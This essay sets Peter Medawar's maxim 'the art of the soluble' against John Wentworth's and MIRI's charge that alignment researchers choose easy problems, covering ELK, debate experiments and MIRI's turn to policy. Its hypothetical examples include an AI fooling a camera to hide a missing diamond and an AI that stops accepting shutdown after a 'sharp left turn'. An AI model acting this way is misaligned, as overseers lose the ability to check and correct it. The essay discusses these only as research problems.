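# Medawar's "Art of the Soluble" and the Argument Against Streetlighting in AI Alignment

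## What Medawar meant by the art of the soluble

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their makers intend. Researchers disagree about which parts of the problem to work on. Prosaic alignment studies present machine-learning systems, on the expectation that powerful AI will resemble them. A typical project trains a language model to behave a certain way and then measures how well the training held. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agents and reasoning are, meant to apply to any powerful AI, however it is built. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hold that the field is failing because its members pick problems they can solve over problems that matter.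 Peter Medawar (1915–1987), a British immunologist who shared the 1960 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, thought that good scientists pay close attention to what they can solve. He had biology in mind and took no part in any argument about AI. His rule still seems to defend what Wentworth and the MIRI researchers attack, but whether it does depends on what he meant by it.

### The quarrel with Koestler

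The phrase "the art of the soluble" comes from a hostile book review. In 1964 Arthur Koestler, the Hungarian-British novelist who wrote *Darkness at Noon*, published *The Act of Creation*, which argued that artistic originality and scientific discovery both come from "bisociation", the joining of two trains of thought that nobody had connected before. Koestler meant this as science. When one reviewer treated the book as a set of digressions, he protested in a letter printed in The Spectator (*The Act of Creation*, 1964) that it put forward a single psychological theory. *Anti-reductionism at the Confluence of Philosophy and Science* (Stark, 2016) shows from his correspondence that he also worked hard to win scientists over. The physicist Dennis Gábor and the neurobiologist Holger Hyden read drafts, and the psychologist Cyril Burt wrote a preface.

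Medawar reviewed Koestler's book in the *New Statesman* on 19 June 1964. Koestler had complained that scientists neglect deep questions, including the genetics of behaviour. Medawar wrote that Koestler, "like other amateurs", could not see why scientists so often seem to "shirk" fundamental or challenging problems. He adapted the old saying that politics is the art of the possible, writing that research "is surely the art of the soluble". In his private notes for the review, which Stark found among his papers, he said more bluntly that biologists had left the genetics of behaviour alone because it was bloody difficult.

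Koestler and Medawar agreed that scientists were neglecting some important questions, but disagreed about why. Koestler suspected a failure of nerve or vision, while Medawar thought that biologists saw the questions clearly but had no way to study them. The difference matters in practice because criticism might make timid scientists bolder, but it won't give them a method. The genetics of behaviour developed more or less as Medawar's diagnosis would suggest. In 1967 the American biologist Seymour Benzer published a way of sorting mutant fruit flies by how they respond to light, and in 1971 he and Ronald Konopka reported mutations in a single gene that change a fly's daily rhythm. Other researchers took up the question once Benzer had found a way to study it.

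One can read the review less charitably, as a professional telling an outsider to keep out. Stark thinks its main target was Koestler's lack of laboratory experience, and Medawar sounds impatient in his letters to the magazine's editor ("Curse Koestler!"). But the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had known Koestler for more than forty years, disagreed after rereading the review and Medawar's later rejoinder. He wrote in the London Review of Books that he found a rational assessment of Koestler's mistakes and no prejudice against an amateur. Medawar's point about solubility concerns scientists and their problems, so its truth doesn't depend on his attitude to Koestler.

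### Easy, not hopeless, or most important

Medawar (1967) reprinted the review as the fifth essay in *The Art of the Soluble*, a collection that takes its title from the review. In *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*, Taylor (2008) quotes more of the passage than most people who use the phrase do, and the sentences around the famous one contain most of the argument.

Medawar wrote that nobody admires a scientist for failing at problems "that lie beyond his competence". He compared research with politics, calling both "immensely practical-minded affairs". He then wrote that "good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve", because they have a professional duty to solve problems and "not merely to grapple with them". He concluded that this is why some of the most important problems in biology had not yet reached the agenda of practical research.

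People who know only the slogan might read it in at least three ways: "choose easy problems", "avoid hopeless ones", or "choose the most important problem you can solve". Suppose a biologist is deciding whether to catalogue the bristles on a beetle, find out how a common parasite gets into the liver, or explain consciousness. She would certainly succeed with the catalogue, but nobody needs it. The parasite question matters a good deal, and her methods can probably answer it. Consciousness matters enormously, but she has no first step towards explaining it. On the first reading, she should choose the beetle. The second rules out consciousness but gives her no reason to prefer the parasite to the beetle. Only the third favours the parasite.

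Medawar's sentence has the form of the last rule. Let *S* be the set of problems that a scientist thinks she can solve, and let *I*(*p*) be the importance of a problem *p*. Under the maxim, she should choose the *p* in *S* with the largest *I*(*p*). Solubility determines only which problems are in *S*, so a very easy problem ranks no higher for being easy. The words "most important" therefore rule out reading the slogan as an excuse for timidity. It probably sounds like one out of context because the remark about failure, taken alone, would support only avoiding hopeless problems.

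In a chapter of his later book *Advice to a Young Scientist* (1979) on what to do research on, Medawar told scientists of any age who want to make important discoveries to study important problems. Today in Science History's *Sir Peter B. Medawar Quotes on Discovery* quotes him as saying that "Dull or piffling problems yield dull or piffling answers". He didn't think interest was reason enough to study a problem, because, as Farnam Street quotes him, "almost any problem is interesting if it is studied in sufficient depth". The answer also had to matter to science or to mankind. The same chapter distinguishes a movement, such as molecular genetics, from a fashion, such as a new technique for staining tissue that everyone wants to try. Medawar saw working on something because the tool is to hand as a recognisable mistake. Similarly, he thought Oxford and Cambridge had produced plenty of young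 scientists in the 1950s as brilliant as James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, but that Watson had "something important to be clever about".

Other biologists took the phrase in the same double sense. When the website Edge asked the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams what question he was asking himself, he replied that he could not think of one worth sending. He wanted a question of great intellectual or practical interest that somebody had some hope of solving. In *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?*, Williams (1998) judged "the art of the soluble" not very useful as a definition of science but still a good point. In *A guide to increased creativity in research*, the ecologist Craig Loehle (1990) plotted the payoff from working on a problem against its difficulty. He named the hump in the middle of the curve the "Medawar zone", where problems are hard enough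 to be worth solving but not so hard that the work fails. The curve is useful, but it changes Medawar's rule slightly by treating difficulty as a stand-in for importance, as if the two rose together. Medawar kept them separate, so under his rule a scientist who finds a very important problem that happens to be easy should solve it right away.

### Soluble by whom, and when

In Medawar's maxim, whether a problem is soluble depends on who tries to solve it and when. "Competence" belongs to a person, so one scientist can solve a problem that another cannot. A problem that nobody can solve this year may be solved by an undergraduate after someone builds the right instrument. Medawar also allowed for change over time by saying "not yet". He was describing biology's agenda in the 1960s and did not say that the problems missing from it would stay off it.

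A soluble problem can still take decades to solve. The chemist Max Perutz, discussing Medawar's advice in *True Science* in the London Review of Books, mentioned that the structure of haemoglobin had taken him 22 years. It would be odd to say he had failed to follow the maxim, since he had a method, the scattering of X-rays by crystals, and reasons to think it would eventually work.

Medawar's maxim concerns problems that scientists "think they can solve", so following it requires a forecast, and his own forecasts were sometimes bad. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Sir Peter B. Medawar* includes his confession that he had twice spent two "scientifically profitless" years looking for evidence for hypotheses that he loved and that proved groundless. The New York Review of Books' *High on Science* (1990) describes his futile experiments on how pigment spreads through skin. A scientist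 can follow the rule faithfully and still lose years. The rule also doesn't specify how confident a scientist must be that she can solve a problem, so a cautious person and a bold one could both claim to follow it while doing very different work.

Medawar elsewhere described the art of research as that of "making difficult problems soluble by devising means of getting at them". This is the most important complication for anyone who wants to use him against people who attack hard problems. A scientist who devises the means, rather than simply waiting for a problem to ripen, is for a while working on a problem that nobody can yet solve. The maxim permits this if the means look achievable. It is less clear how the maxim applies to a scientist who has neither the solution nor any idea of what the means would be.

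### Skin, calves and mice

Medawar's best-known research, which began during the Second World War, shows an important problem becoming soluble. According to *Discover*'s *The End of the Self*, Medawar, then a zoologist at Oxford, was sitting in his garden with his family when a Royal Air Force plane came down nearby. (*Discover* dates this to 1944, which must be too late, because Medawar's first paper on skin grafts appeared in 1943.) An airman survived with terrible burns, and a doctor asked Medawar whether he could suggest anything.

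Surgeons could cover a burn with skin from elsewhere on the patient's body. If the patient had too little left, they needed a donor, but a graft from another person heals into place, then becomes inflamed, ulcerates and sloughs off. The exceptions, according to The New York Review of Books, are grafts between identical twins and grafts between mice so inbred that they are almost genetically identical. In Glasgow, Medawar and the surgeon Thomas Gibson treated a badly burned woman with small pieces of her own skin and of her brother's. Her own skin took, but her brother's did not, and her body destroyed a second batch from him faster than the first. A faster response to a second exposure is characteristic of an immune reaction, and Medawar's experiments on rabbits, published in 1944, confirmed that an immune reaction was the cause.

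Medawar now knew why grafts failed but had no idea how to prevent it. By his own later maxim, getting one person's body to accept another's tissue was at this stage a problem to leave alone. In a lecture kept by the Lindau Nobel Mediatheque, he recalled predictions that nobody would ever transplant organs between individuals. He had heard them above all from geneticists, whom he drily called "so much wiser than we are".

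Medawar found a way into the problem through cattle. In 1948 Hugh Donald, who studied the genetics of farm animals, wanted to know how to tell identical twin calves from non-identical ones. Medawar thought skin grafts would obviously settle it, because identical twins would accept skin from each other and non-identical twins would reject it. He and his colleague Rupert Billingham tried this, but the test was useless because nearly all the twins kept their grafts, including male-female pairs, which cannot be identical. Work that the American geneticist Ray Owen had published in 1945 explained the result. Twin calves usually share a blood supply in the womb, and each still carries some of the other's blood cells as an adult. In 1949 the Australian immunologists Frank Macfarlane Burnet and Frank Fenner had drawn on Owen's finding to suggest that an animal does not react against foreign cells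 that it meets early enough in life.

Billingham, Medawar and Leslie Brent, a doctoral student, tested that suggestion by doing deliberately in mice what happens by accident in cattle, and published the result in *Nature* in October 1953. They used two inbred strains, the brown CBA and the white A. Inbreeding made every A mouse as good a donor as any other, and it made rejection regular, with A skin normally lasting about 11 days on a CBA mouse. They injected CBA fetuses, a few days before birth, with living cells from an adult A mouse. In the litter they described most fully, five healthy young were born, and each received a graft of A skin at eight weeks. Eleven days later, two of the grafts were breaking down. The other three looked like the animal's own skin, except that they were white, and they remained healthy for weeks afterwards.

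Three mice out of five is a small number, but rejection practically never failed, so even three exceptions needed explaining. In further tests, mice that accepted A skin still rejected skin from a third strain, so the injection had not simply weakened their defences. When the experimenters gave a tolerant mouse lymph node tissue from an ordinary CBA mouse that had already rejected A skin, the white graft died. The graft had been open to attack all along, but the tolerant mouse had lacked the cells to attack it. The three experimenters named the effect actively acquired tolerance. *Medawar's legacy to cellular immunology and clinical transplantation* (Simpson, 2015) discusses their full account, published in 1956.

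The problem was as important in 1944 as in 1953, but by 1953 Medawar had a natural example of something thought impossible, a guess about its cause, and a breed of mouse that let him test the guess in a repeatable experiment. He had also narrowed the question to whether transplantation between genetically different individuals was possible in principle, and experiments with the mice showed that it was. Surgeons could not use the method, because no one can inject a patient before birth with cells from a future donor. The kidney transplants of the 1960s depended instead on drugs that suppress the immune system. According to the Lindau Nobel Mediatheque, Medawar declined the title "father of transplantation" and stressed that his findings did not lead directly to modern transplant surgery.

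The calves fit the maxim less well. Telling identical twin cattle from fraternal ones was useful to breeders, but nobody would have put it among the most important problems Medawar could have solved in 1948. He took it on because Donald asked, and he was confident he already knew the result. Someone who followed the maxim strictly might have turned Donald down.

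## The argument that alignment researchers search where it is easy

Medawar took on the twin calves because he thought the answer was obvious, and he was lucky that they led to something important. John Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers also choose problems that look easy, and that these problems mostly lead nowhere. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) begins with the old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

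Streetlighting, Wentworth's word for the same mistake in research, means working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on, whether or not the answer matters. This differs from working on a tractable problem, where a given amount of work should bring a lot of progress. Two researchers might run the same experiment on a language model. One expects a result within a year and has reason to think it will apply to much more capable systems. The other chose the experiment only because he can get a result within a year, so only he is streetlighting. The drunk, too, would have been sensible to start near the lamp if he had dropped his keys somewhere between it and the park. So anyone who accuses a researcher of streetlighting needs some idea of where the important answers are likely to be.

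Wentworth thinks that what alignment researchers need to find is far from where it is easy to search. In *The Plan*, his first outline of a research agenda, he wrote that no reasonable amount of work on how far gliders fly "will get one to the moon". He objected to counting a better score on a convenient measure as progress towards alignment. He did not object to engineering itself, and pointed out that failed attempts to build amplifiers had led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors.

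### Alice, Bob and Carol

The argument of the 2024 post runs roughly as follows:

1. Most alignment researchers work on problems that are easy and that are not plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival.
2. Researchers carry on, and funders keep paying them, when they have visible results, which come sooner on easy problems.
3. Newcomers who glimpse a hard problem usually see no first step and turn back to something easier.
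4. Some people, most notably physicists, do see a first step, so they neither turn back nor run out of results.
5. The field should therefore recruit such people and give them a community mostly separate from the present one.

Wentworth takes the claim about what most researchers work on as given. He says that he isn't trying to persuade people who reject it, and that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. He refers sceptics to his earlier posts on particular proposals and to one by Nate Soares of MIRI. The post therefore explains streetlighting but gives very little evidence that the field is doing it.

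Most of the explanation is a story about selection. Alice and Bob are new computer science graduates. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check the report. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Alice comes to understand why ELK is hard, realizes she is making no progress on it, and moves to technical governance, research on how to regulate AI in practice. Bob gets some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he keeps working on debate and his funders keep supporting him.

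The argument doesn't require anyone to be lazy or dishonest. Suppose 100 newcomers start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and that each year 20 percent of the people on hard problems and 80 percent of the people on easy ones have enough results to continue. After two years, 4 people are left on the hard problems and 64 on the easy ones. The result would be the same if the easy problems were the ones that mattered. Wentworth acknowledges in a parenthesis that under this model it is "totally possible that the easy things are the right things". The model is a good reason not to judge a line of work by how many people pursue it, but it can't show that popular work is worthless.

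He thinks the same thing happens to theories. In his story, "Sam", the head of an AI company, wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but also needs a safety strategy. "Eliezer" tells him that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. "Paul" has a view that can barely be read as permitting racing, and Sam adopts it, although nobody has refuted Eliezer's. The names clearly refer to Sam Altman of OpenAI, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano, who helped to devise ELK.

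Wentworth adds Carol to explain why newcomers drift towards easy problems before anyone has judged their results, which selection doesn't explain. She is also reading about ELK, and she notices the problem of sensor tampering. Suppose people check that an AI is guarding a diamond by looking through a camera. If the AI can put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, they will see a diamond whether or not the real one is there. They can't find the fault by trial and error, and if they train the AI on what the camera shows, they may reward it for using the photograph. Carol briefly wonders whether one could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth considers this her first thought about the core of ELK. She doesn't see where to begin, and within seconds she flinches and goes back to something easier.

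On this account, Carol finds her reasons only afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and say the problem is impossible without it. She may say the easier version is useful progress at the margin, or that it will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder version. Most often she doesn't think about it, because her friends treat her work as useful. Wentworth says the details hardly matter, because if someone argues her out of one reason she will promptly find another.

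The details matter for judging whether Carol is right. Medawar's inbred mice were also a drastic simplification, since no patient has a supply of genetically identical donors, and they made the problem soluble. Wentworth mentions one piece of evidence for the flinch, a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* in one go. The exercise apparently produced the "impossible without this assumption" response very reliably, which makes it plausible that people flinch from hard problems. But someone who chose a simpler case after careful thought may give the same reasons as someone who flinched, and Wentworth offers no way to distinguish them.

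This account combines Koestler's explanation with Medawar's. Carol has the failure of nerve that Koestler suspected in biologists, and Alice lacks a method, which was Medawar's diagnosis. Wentworth's remedy is closer to Medawar's view, because he wants more skilled researchers rather than braver ones. He blames recruitment through the student clubs of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. The clubs attract fairly typical science students, who in his view lack the skill to see a first step. He puts the level needed at roughly that of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He has also tried training people, but thinks nothing replaces years of technical study. His evidence is mostly his own experience, including the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment.

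A problem can be soluble for one person and not for another, as Medawar also thought, and the remedy depends on this. Wentworth says that Alice "correctly realized" she had no traction. He doesn't say that she should have stayed with ELK, and he insists that somebody, at some point, must have traction on the hard problems. Medawar would have given Alice the same advice. Wentworth and Medawar would still disagree about Bob, whose problem is soluble but doesn't matter if Wentworth is right about debate.

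### "If it seems pretty solvable"

Wentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (July 2022) describes how he judges the project ideas that people bring him. His first rule is to work on the "Hard Parts", the obstacles that researchers run into repeatedly and have no idea how to overcome. His examples are understanding agency better in general and understanding what goes on inside trained networks. He adds a test: "If it seems pretty solvable, it's probably not a Hard Part."

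Medawar and Wentworth conflict most sharply here. Medawar's maxim tells scientists to choose among the problems they think they can solve. Wentworth's test amounts to saying that these problems barely overlap with the hard parts. A researcher who followed both rules to the letter would have almost nothing to work on.

The test makes more sense as a way to recognise hard parts than as a preference for difficulty. If an obstacle blocks every plan, many people have probably tried to remove it, and a newcomer who thinks she can do so in six months has more likely misunderstood it than found something they all missed. But the test stops working once somebody finds a promising approach. By 1953 transplantation between individuals seemed solvable in principle, at least to three researchers who had suitable mice, and it was as important as it had been in 1944. Someone who applied Wentworth's test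 mechanically would have rejected the problem just as it became worth working on.

Wentworth also argues that researchers can spend years trying to avoid a hard part of the problem, and that if they fail, the field is no closer to solving it. He thinks this is why alignment research seems not to build on itself. In what he admits is not the most charitable summary, he lists the most common ways of avoiding the hard parts as leaving them to a future AI, ignoring them on the grounds that there isn't enough time, and recruiting other people in the hope that they will solve them. His own 2024 remedy is a recruiting plan, although he has also continued his research. One commenter asked what to do if a hard part is impossible, and suggested trying to prove that it is, because such a proof often means only that the problem needs restating.

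### The sharp left turn

People who agree that the field avoids the hard parts of alignment sometimes disagree about what those parts are. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, describes one that he thinks every workable plan will probably have to face. He expects that an AI will at some point start to generalise far beyond its training and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn", and he expects the AI's abilities to carry over to the new fields without the good behaviour that its makers trained into it.

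His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, but apes could not reason about genes, so it gave them hunger and a liking for sex. Humans can reason about genes, yet they did not start to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Soares thinks abilities generalise better than goals because very different tasks all reward the same habits of accurate thinking, whereas nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards the ones its makers want. He imagines a company that trains its systems to accept shutdown in video games and to answer moral questions correctly, and concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the company's system is still good at thinking but no longer accepts shutdown.

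Soares says that he is summarising this view rather than arguing for it in full. One case of evolution is thin support for a forecast about machines that people design and test. He also concedes that his view has an "inconvenient property". He expects little further warning before the turn, so good behaviour in present systems hardly counts against it. This is difficult for prosaic researchers, because he has already discounted the results they can get. He does name some things that could change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence.

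In a companion post, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares goes through about a dozen proposals through imaginary conversations and warns that he has probably misrepresented some of them. ELK gets one of the longer replies. In the version he considers, developers train a second system alongside the AI to report what the AI knows. A third system uses the reports to find bad behaviour, and training then removes it.

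Soares sees three problems. First, the AI may gain its most important abilities outside training, much as humans accumulated technology through culture rather than genes, so further training may not correct it quickly enough. Second, its concepts may change until the reporting system can't read them. He compares this to scanning our ancestors' brains throughout evolution. A scientist might learn to decode what a primate sees, then be lost when its descendants begin to think about topology. Third, a reporting system that kept up would itself have to be extremely capable, and the developers would need a way to keep it honest through its own left turn.

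The objections depend largely on how abrupt the change is. If an AI gains most of its abilities gradually and in training, its developers can improve the reporting system in step. Soares makes a similar point when he complains that the plan assumes slow gains from training, and so assumes the hard problem away. Wentworth, however, uses ELK as his example of a hard problem, and Alice's work on it comes to nothing because she can't make progress. Both men think the field searches in the wrong place, but they disagree about whether ELK is one of the hard problems, so an outsider who wanted to stop streetlighting would still have to decide which of them to believe.

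Soares asks whether a proposal would solve a hard part of the problem if it succeeded on its own terms, even if it doesn't look promising. He praised Wentworth's research on natural abstractions on those grounds, though he didn't expect it to work. He added that a hundred fairly unrelated proposals of that kind, with two hundred people working on them, might put the odds in humanity's favour. If the proposals were independent and each had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Each researcher would be breaking Medawar's rule, since none could reasonably expect their own attempt to succeed, but the field might still be right to want all the attempts. However, the proposals may all fail together if they share a mistaken assumption.

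Soares argued in 2022 that alignment was "normally hard", comparable to sciences that people had mastered before, rather than extraordinarily hard. He feared "death by problem not assailed", which is close to Koestler's complaint about biologists.

### Hamming's condition

Wentworth's heading for the rule about hard parts, "Tackle the Hamming Problems, Don't Avoid Them", refers to Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs. In *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) recalled joining the chemists at lunch and asking them what the important problems in their field were, then which important problems they were working on, and finally why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and would not lead to anything important. Wentworth's exercise *Research Hamming Questions* takes researchers through these questions and many variations, such as what a perfected version of their field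 would have achieved.

The exercise leaves out Hamming's definition of importance. He told his audience in 1986 that nobody at Bell Labs had worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He did not count these as important problems because, in his view, an important problem needed "a reasonable attack" as well as large consequences. Medawar treated importance and solubility as separate requirements, whereas Hamming made solubility part of importance. In practice they would reject the same problems. A hard part, as Wentworth defines it, is something "we have no idea how to solve", so it does not yet count as important by Hamming's definition.

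One reader of the exercise quoted Hamming's definition of an important problem and concluded that if neither agent foundations nor work on corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction) counts as a reasonable attack, Hamming would not have called alignment important. Another replied that Hamming's scheme doesn't quite fit a field with no settled methods, where researchers can learn by attempting something that would be easy if they understood what was going on. That seems fair. Without settled methods, nobody can be sure what a reasonable attack looks like, but nobody can be very sure which parts of the problem are hard either.

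Hamming's views also give Wentworth a good deal of support. He complained that the average scientist does "routine safe work" almost all the time. He thought great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind while they look for an attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. But he also warned against working only on great problems. He thought Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was one of several scientists who did less after early fame because they stopped planting "the little acorns" from which oaks grow.

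Wentworth's own research fits this picture better than his slogan does. He works on natural abstraction, the idea that physical systems determine which high-level concepts are useful, so that very different minds would arrive at the same ones. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) gives the example of a gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that an observer of any intelligence can soon predict almost nothing about them beyond what follows from the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Wentworth chose the subject because he thinks many different alignment plans get stuck on it. His first step is a mathematical account of summaries like those three quantities, called natural latents, and he says he doesn't yet know what the next step will look like. A commenter doubted that natural latents were much progress and thought Wentworth had generalised from too few examples. Even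 so, Wentworth is trying to devise means of getting at a hard problem, as Medawar recommended.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen takes a harsher view in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025). He warns that people who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will stumble about under the streetlight, so turning to mathematics doesn't avoid the problem. In the comments he compares alignment researchers to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon. In this comparison, most present alignment research is like making nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye, and most agent foundations is like mathematicians amusing themselves, which does lead towards calculus but takes a very long time. After about a decade on the problem, he doesn't especially recommend trying to solve it. He thinks it more important to stop research that makes AI more capable,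 and would rather invest in making people more intelligent. He advises people who want to try anyway to invent complete proposals for safe AGI and find out why they fail, and to do this several times.

### MIRI leaves the problem for later

MIRI has reached much the same position. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on new engineering-heavy projects from 2017, and Soares wrote in December 2020 that those projects had "largely failed". It had also tried hard to solve corrigibility and, as Raemon (2025) recalls in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, brought in some quite smart people to do so. MIRI therefore can't be accused of never having tried the hard problems.

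In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. His reasons were that MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it expected. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was best at research. In May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the new objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. By December MIRI (2024) was saying that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

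MIRI has kept to this course. In November 2025 its governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty meant to halt dangerous advances while keeping present, safe uses of AI. MIRI (2026) repeated in May that building superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. In June, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a channel for AI news and reported six new papers on technical governance.

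The change of strategy is partly a judgement about solubility. MIRI did what Alice did, including moving into technical governance. But Bourgon called the new policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and chose them because every other plan seemed even less likely to. Medawar's maxim doesn't cover that reasoning, because it applies to problems that people think they can solve. MIRI was choosing the better of two unpromising options because it thought everyone's survival depended on one of them working.

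MIRI has not concluded that alignment is insoluble either. A treaty would give researchers more time. According to a footnote in the strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky don't think humanity should attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would have humanity enhance human minds first and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. Medawar held that a problem's solubility depends on who attempts it and when, and MIRI's leaders now hope to change both. This is a considerable shift for Soares, who in 2022 called the problem hard in the normal way.

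One commenter on the update thought the pessimism premature and estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever formed an original line of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compared this to physics, where researchers spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein gave up the idea of absolute rest, and then progress came quickly. The comparison is a good argument for more attempts by people who think differently from MIRI. It is less help in predicting when one of those attempts will succeed, which MIRI's case for a halt depends on.

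## The defence of working on solvable problems in alignment

The researchers whom Wentworth criticises think that solving smaller problems is part of how people find out what the hard parts are and how to approach them. Several of them said so in the comments on his 2024 post, and few defend easy work for its own sake.

### Tractability and perseveration

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, gave the reply closest to Medawar's view. Kwa thinks much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sound way of ranking problems by tractability, and that it does harm only when researchers lose track of relevance. This goes a little further than Medawar's rule, since Kwa would sometimes choose a more tractable problem over a somewhat more important one.

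Kwa first argues that theorists don't agree on what the hard parts are. Wentworth's post refers readers to several lists of core problems, and Kwa points out that the lists all differ. Paul Christiano once answered a list of Yudkowsky's with 27 points of disagreement. Kwa infers that most people's picture of the problem is wrong, so a researcher who refuses to give up hers may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. He calls this perseveration, psychologists' term for repeating a response after it is no longer appropriate.

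Kwa guesses that perseveration has been as large a problem in alignment as streetlighting. He asks readers to consider how many of the leading researchers' agendas from 2018 have made little progress since. Medawar's unproductive years on hypotheses he loved would also count as perseveration. But slow progress doesn't show that an approach is doomed. Perutz's long work on haemoglobin must often have looked unpromising to outsiders.

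Kwa also thinks that many "core hard problems" are observations rather than research questions. Soares's expectation that an AI's abilities will generalise further than its good behaviour might be an example. It may be true and very important, but it doesn't suggest an experiment to run or a theorem to try to prove. The failure of skin grafts between people was also just an observation until Medawar's group turned it into a question they could test in mice. Kwa expects progress in alignment to come from methods that solve a well-defined problem now and will also be useful in plans for much more capable AI.

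He defends simplifying by appealing to a technique associated with the mathematician George Pólya, who advised students stuck on a problem to solve a simpler, related one first. Suppose a student can't find the diagonal of a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*. She can start with the rectangle on the floor of the box, whose diagonal is √(*a*² + *b*²) by Pythagoras's theorem. That diagonal and the height *c* are the two shorter sides of another right-angled triangle, so the diagonal of the box is √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²).

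The technique works here because the student can put the height back and use the same theorem again. Carol's simplification, in Wentworth's story about sensor tampering, could be different. If she assumes that nobody tampers with the camera, she has removed the whole difficulty, and her solution may be no help once she drops the assumption. So Pólya's advice defends working on a simplified problem only when solving it might help solve the full one.

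One person on Wentworth's side replied to the point about disagreement that a number of researchers do agree on several "defeaters". These are failures that will ruin any plan that doesn't address them. He had explained them to tens or hundreds of newcomers, who apparently then chose work that didn't address them. Researchers can agree on a few fatal flaws without agreeing on a complete list, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the newcomers failed to understand the defeaters or understood them and weren't convinced.

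Wentworth and Kwa agree more than they seem to about how people find a first step. Wentworth explained in the comments that he wants people with the training of a physics postdoc mainly because they know so much applied mathematics. He thinks people find a first step by noticing that a hard part of a problem resembles something familiar and borrowing the tools that work there. Physicists mostly developed those tools on problems they could solve.

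### What became of debate

Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, objected to the story of Alice and Bob because he thought it massively overconfident about both ELK and debate. A strong enough theoretical argument can rule out a whole class of solutions, as a proof of impossibility does, but he knew of no such argument against ELK or debate. The usual objections describe a worst case in which a method fails, but a patchwork of imperfect methods might still do well enough in practice. Kidd said he would give up on both directions if he thought the objections ruled that out. Since he doesn't, he regards abandoning them at the first apparent hurdle as another way of flinching, and by that standard Alice may have flinched too, though for better reasons than Carol did.

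Kidd also cited figures against Wentworth's account of recruitment. Only about 20 percent of participants in the last four or so rounds of MATS were undergraduates, and AI safety student groups were the sixth most common source of applicants in the latest round, behind personal recommendations, posts on X and an introductory course. MATS is only one programme, and people may join it years after a student group first interested them, but Wentworth offered less evidence for his account.

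Kidd cites, among other evidence for debate, an experiment from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story, typically several thousand words long, and then debated a hard question about it. One argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. The judge, either a person or another language model, had not read the story. The debaters had three rounds and at most 900 words between them. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, the experimenters tried "consultancy", in which a single model argued for one answer, the wrong one half the time, while the judge asked it questions.

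| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The experimenters then made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them draft several arguments and keep the one that a second model judged most convincing. This made the judges more accurate in debates, because the debater with the right answer gained more from it, but less accurate in consultancy. Debate as a safety method depends on the assumption that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood, and this was the case at least for questions about these stories.

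The debaters knew more than the judges but were not otherwise more capable, and the verified quotations gave the judges firm evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a future model might be stronger than its supervisors in ways other than access to information.

Later results have been mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports the idea that lying convincingly is the harder task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports tests of stronger debaters and weaker judges on coding and logic tasks that a program could check. Debate beat consultancy in the three most capable of the five model pairings. It made no difference in the other two, where judges did much less checking once a critic had joined in. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising right answers and the judge checked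 what the critic said. A single critique, with no rebuttals, brought most of the benefit.

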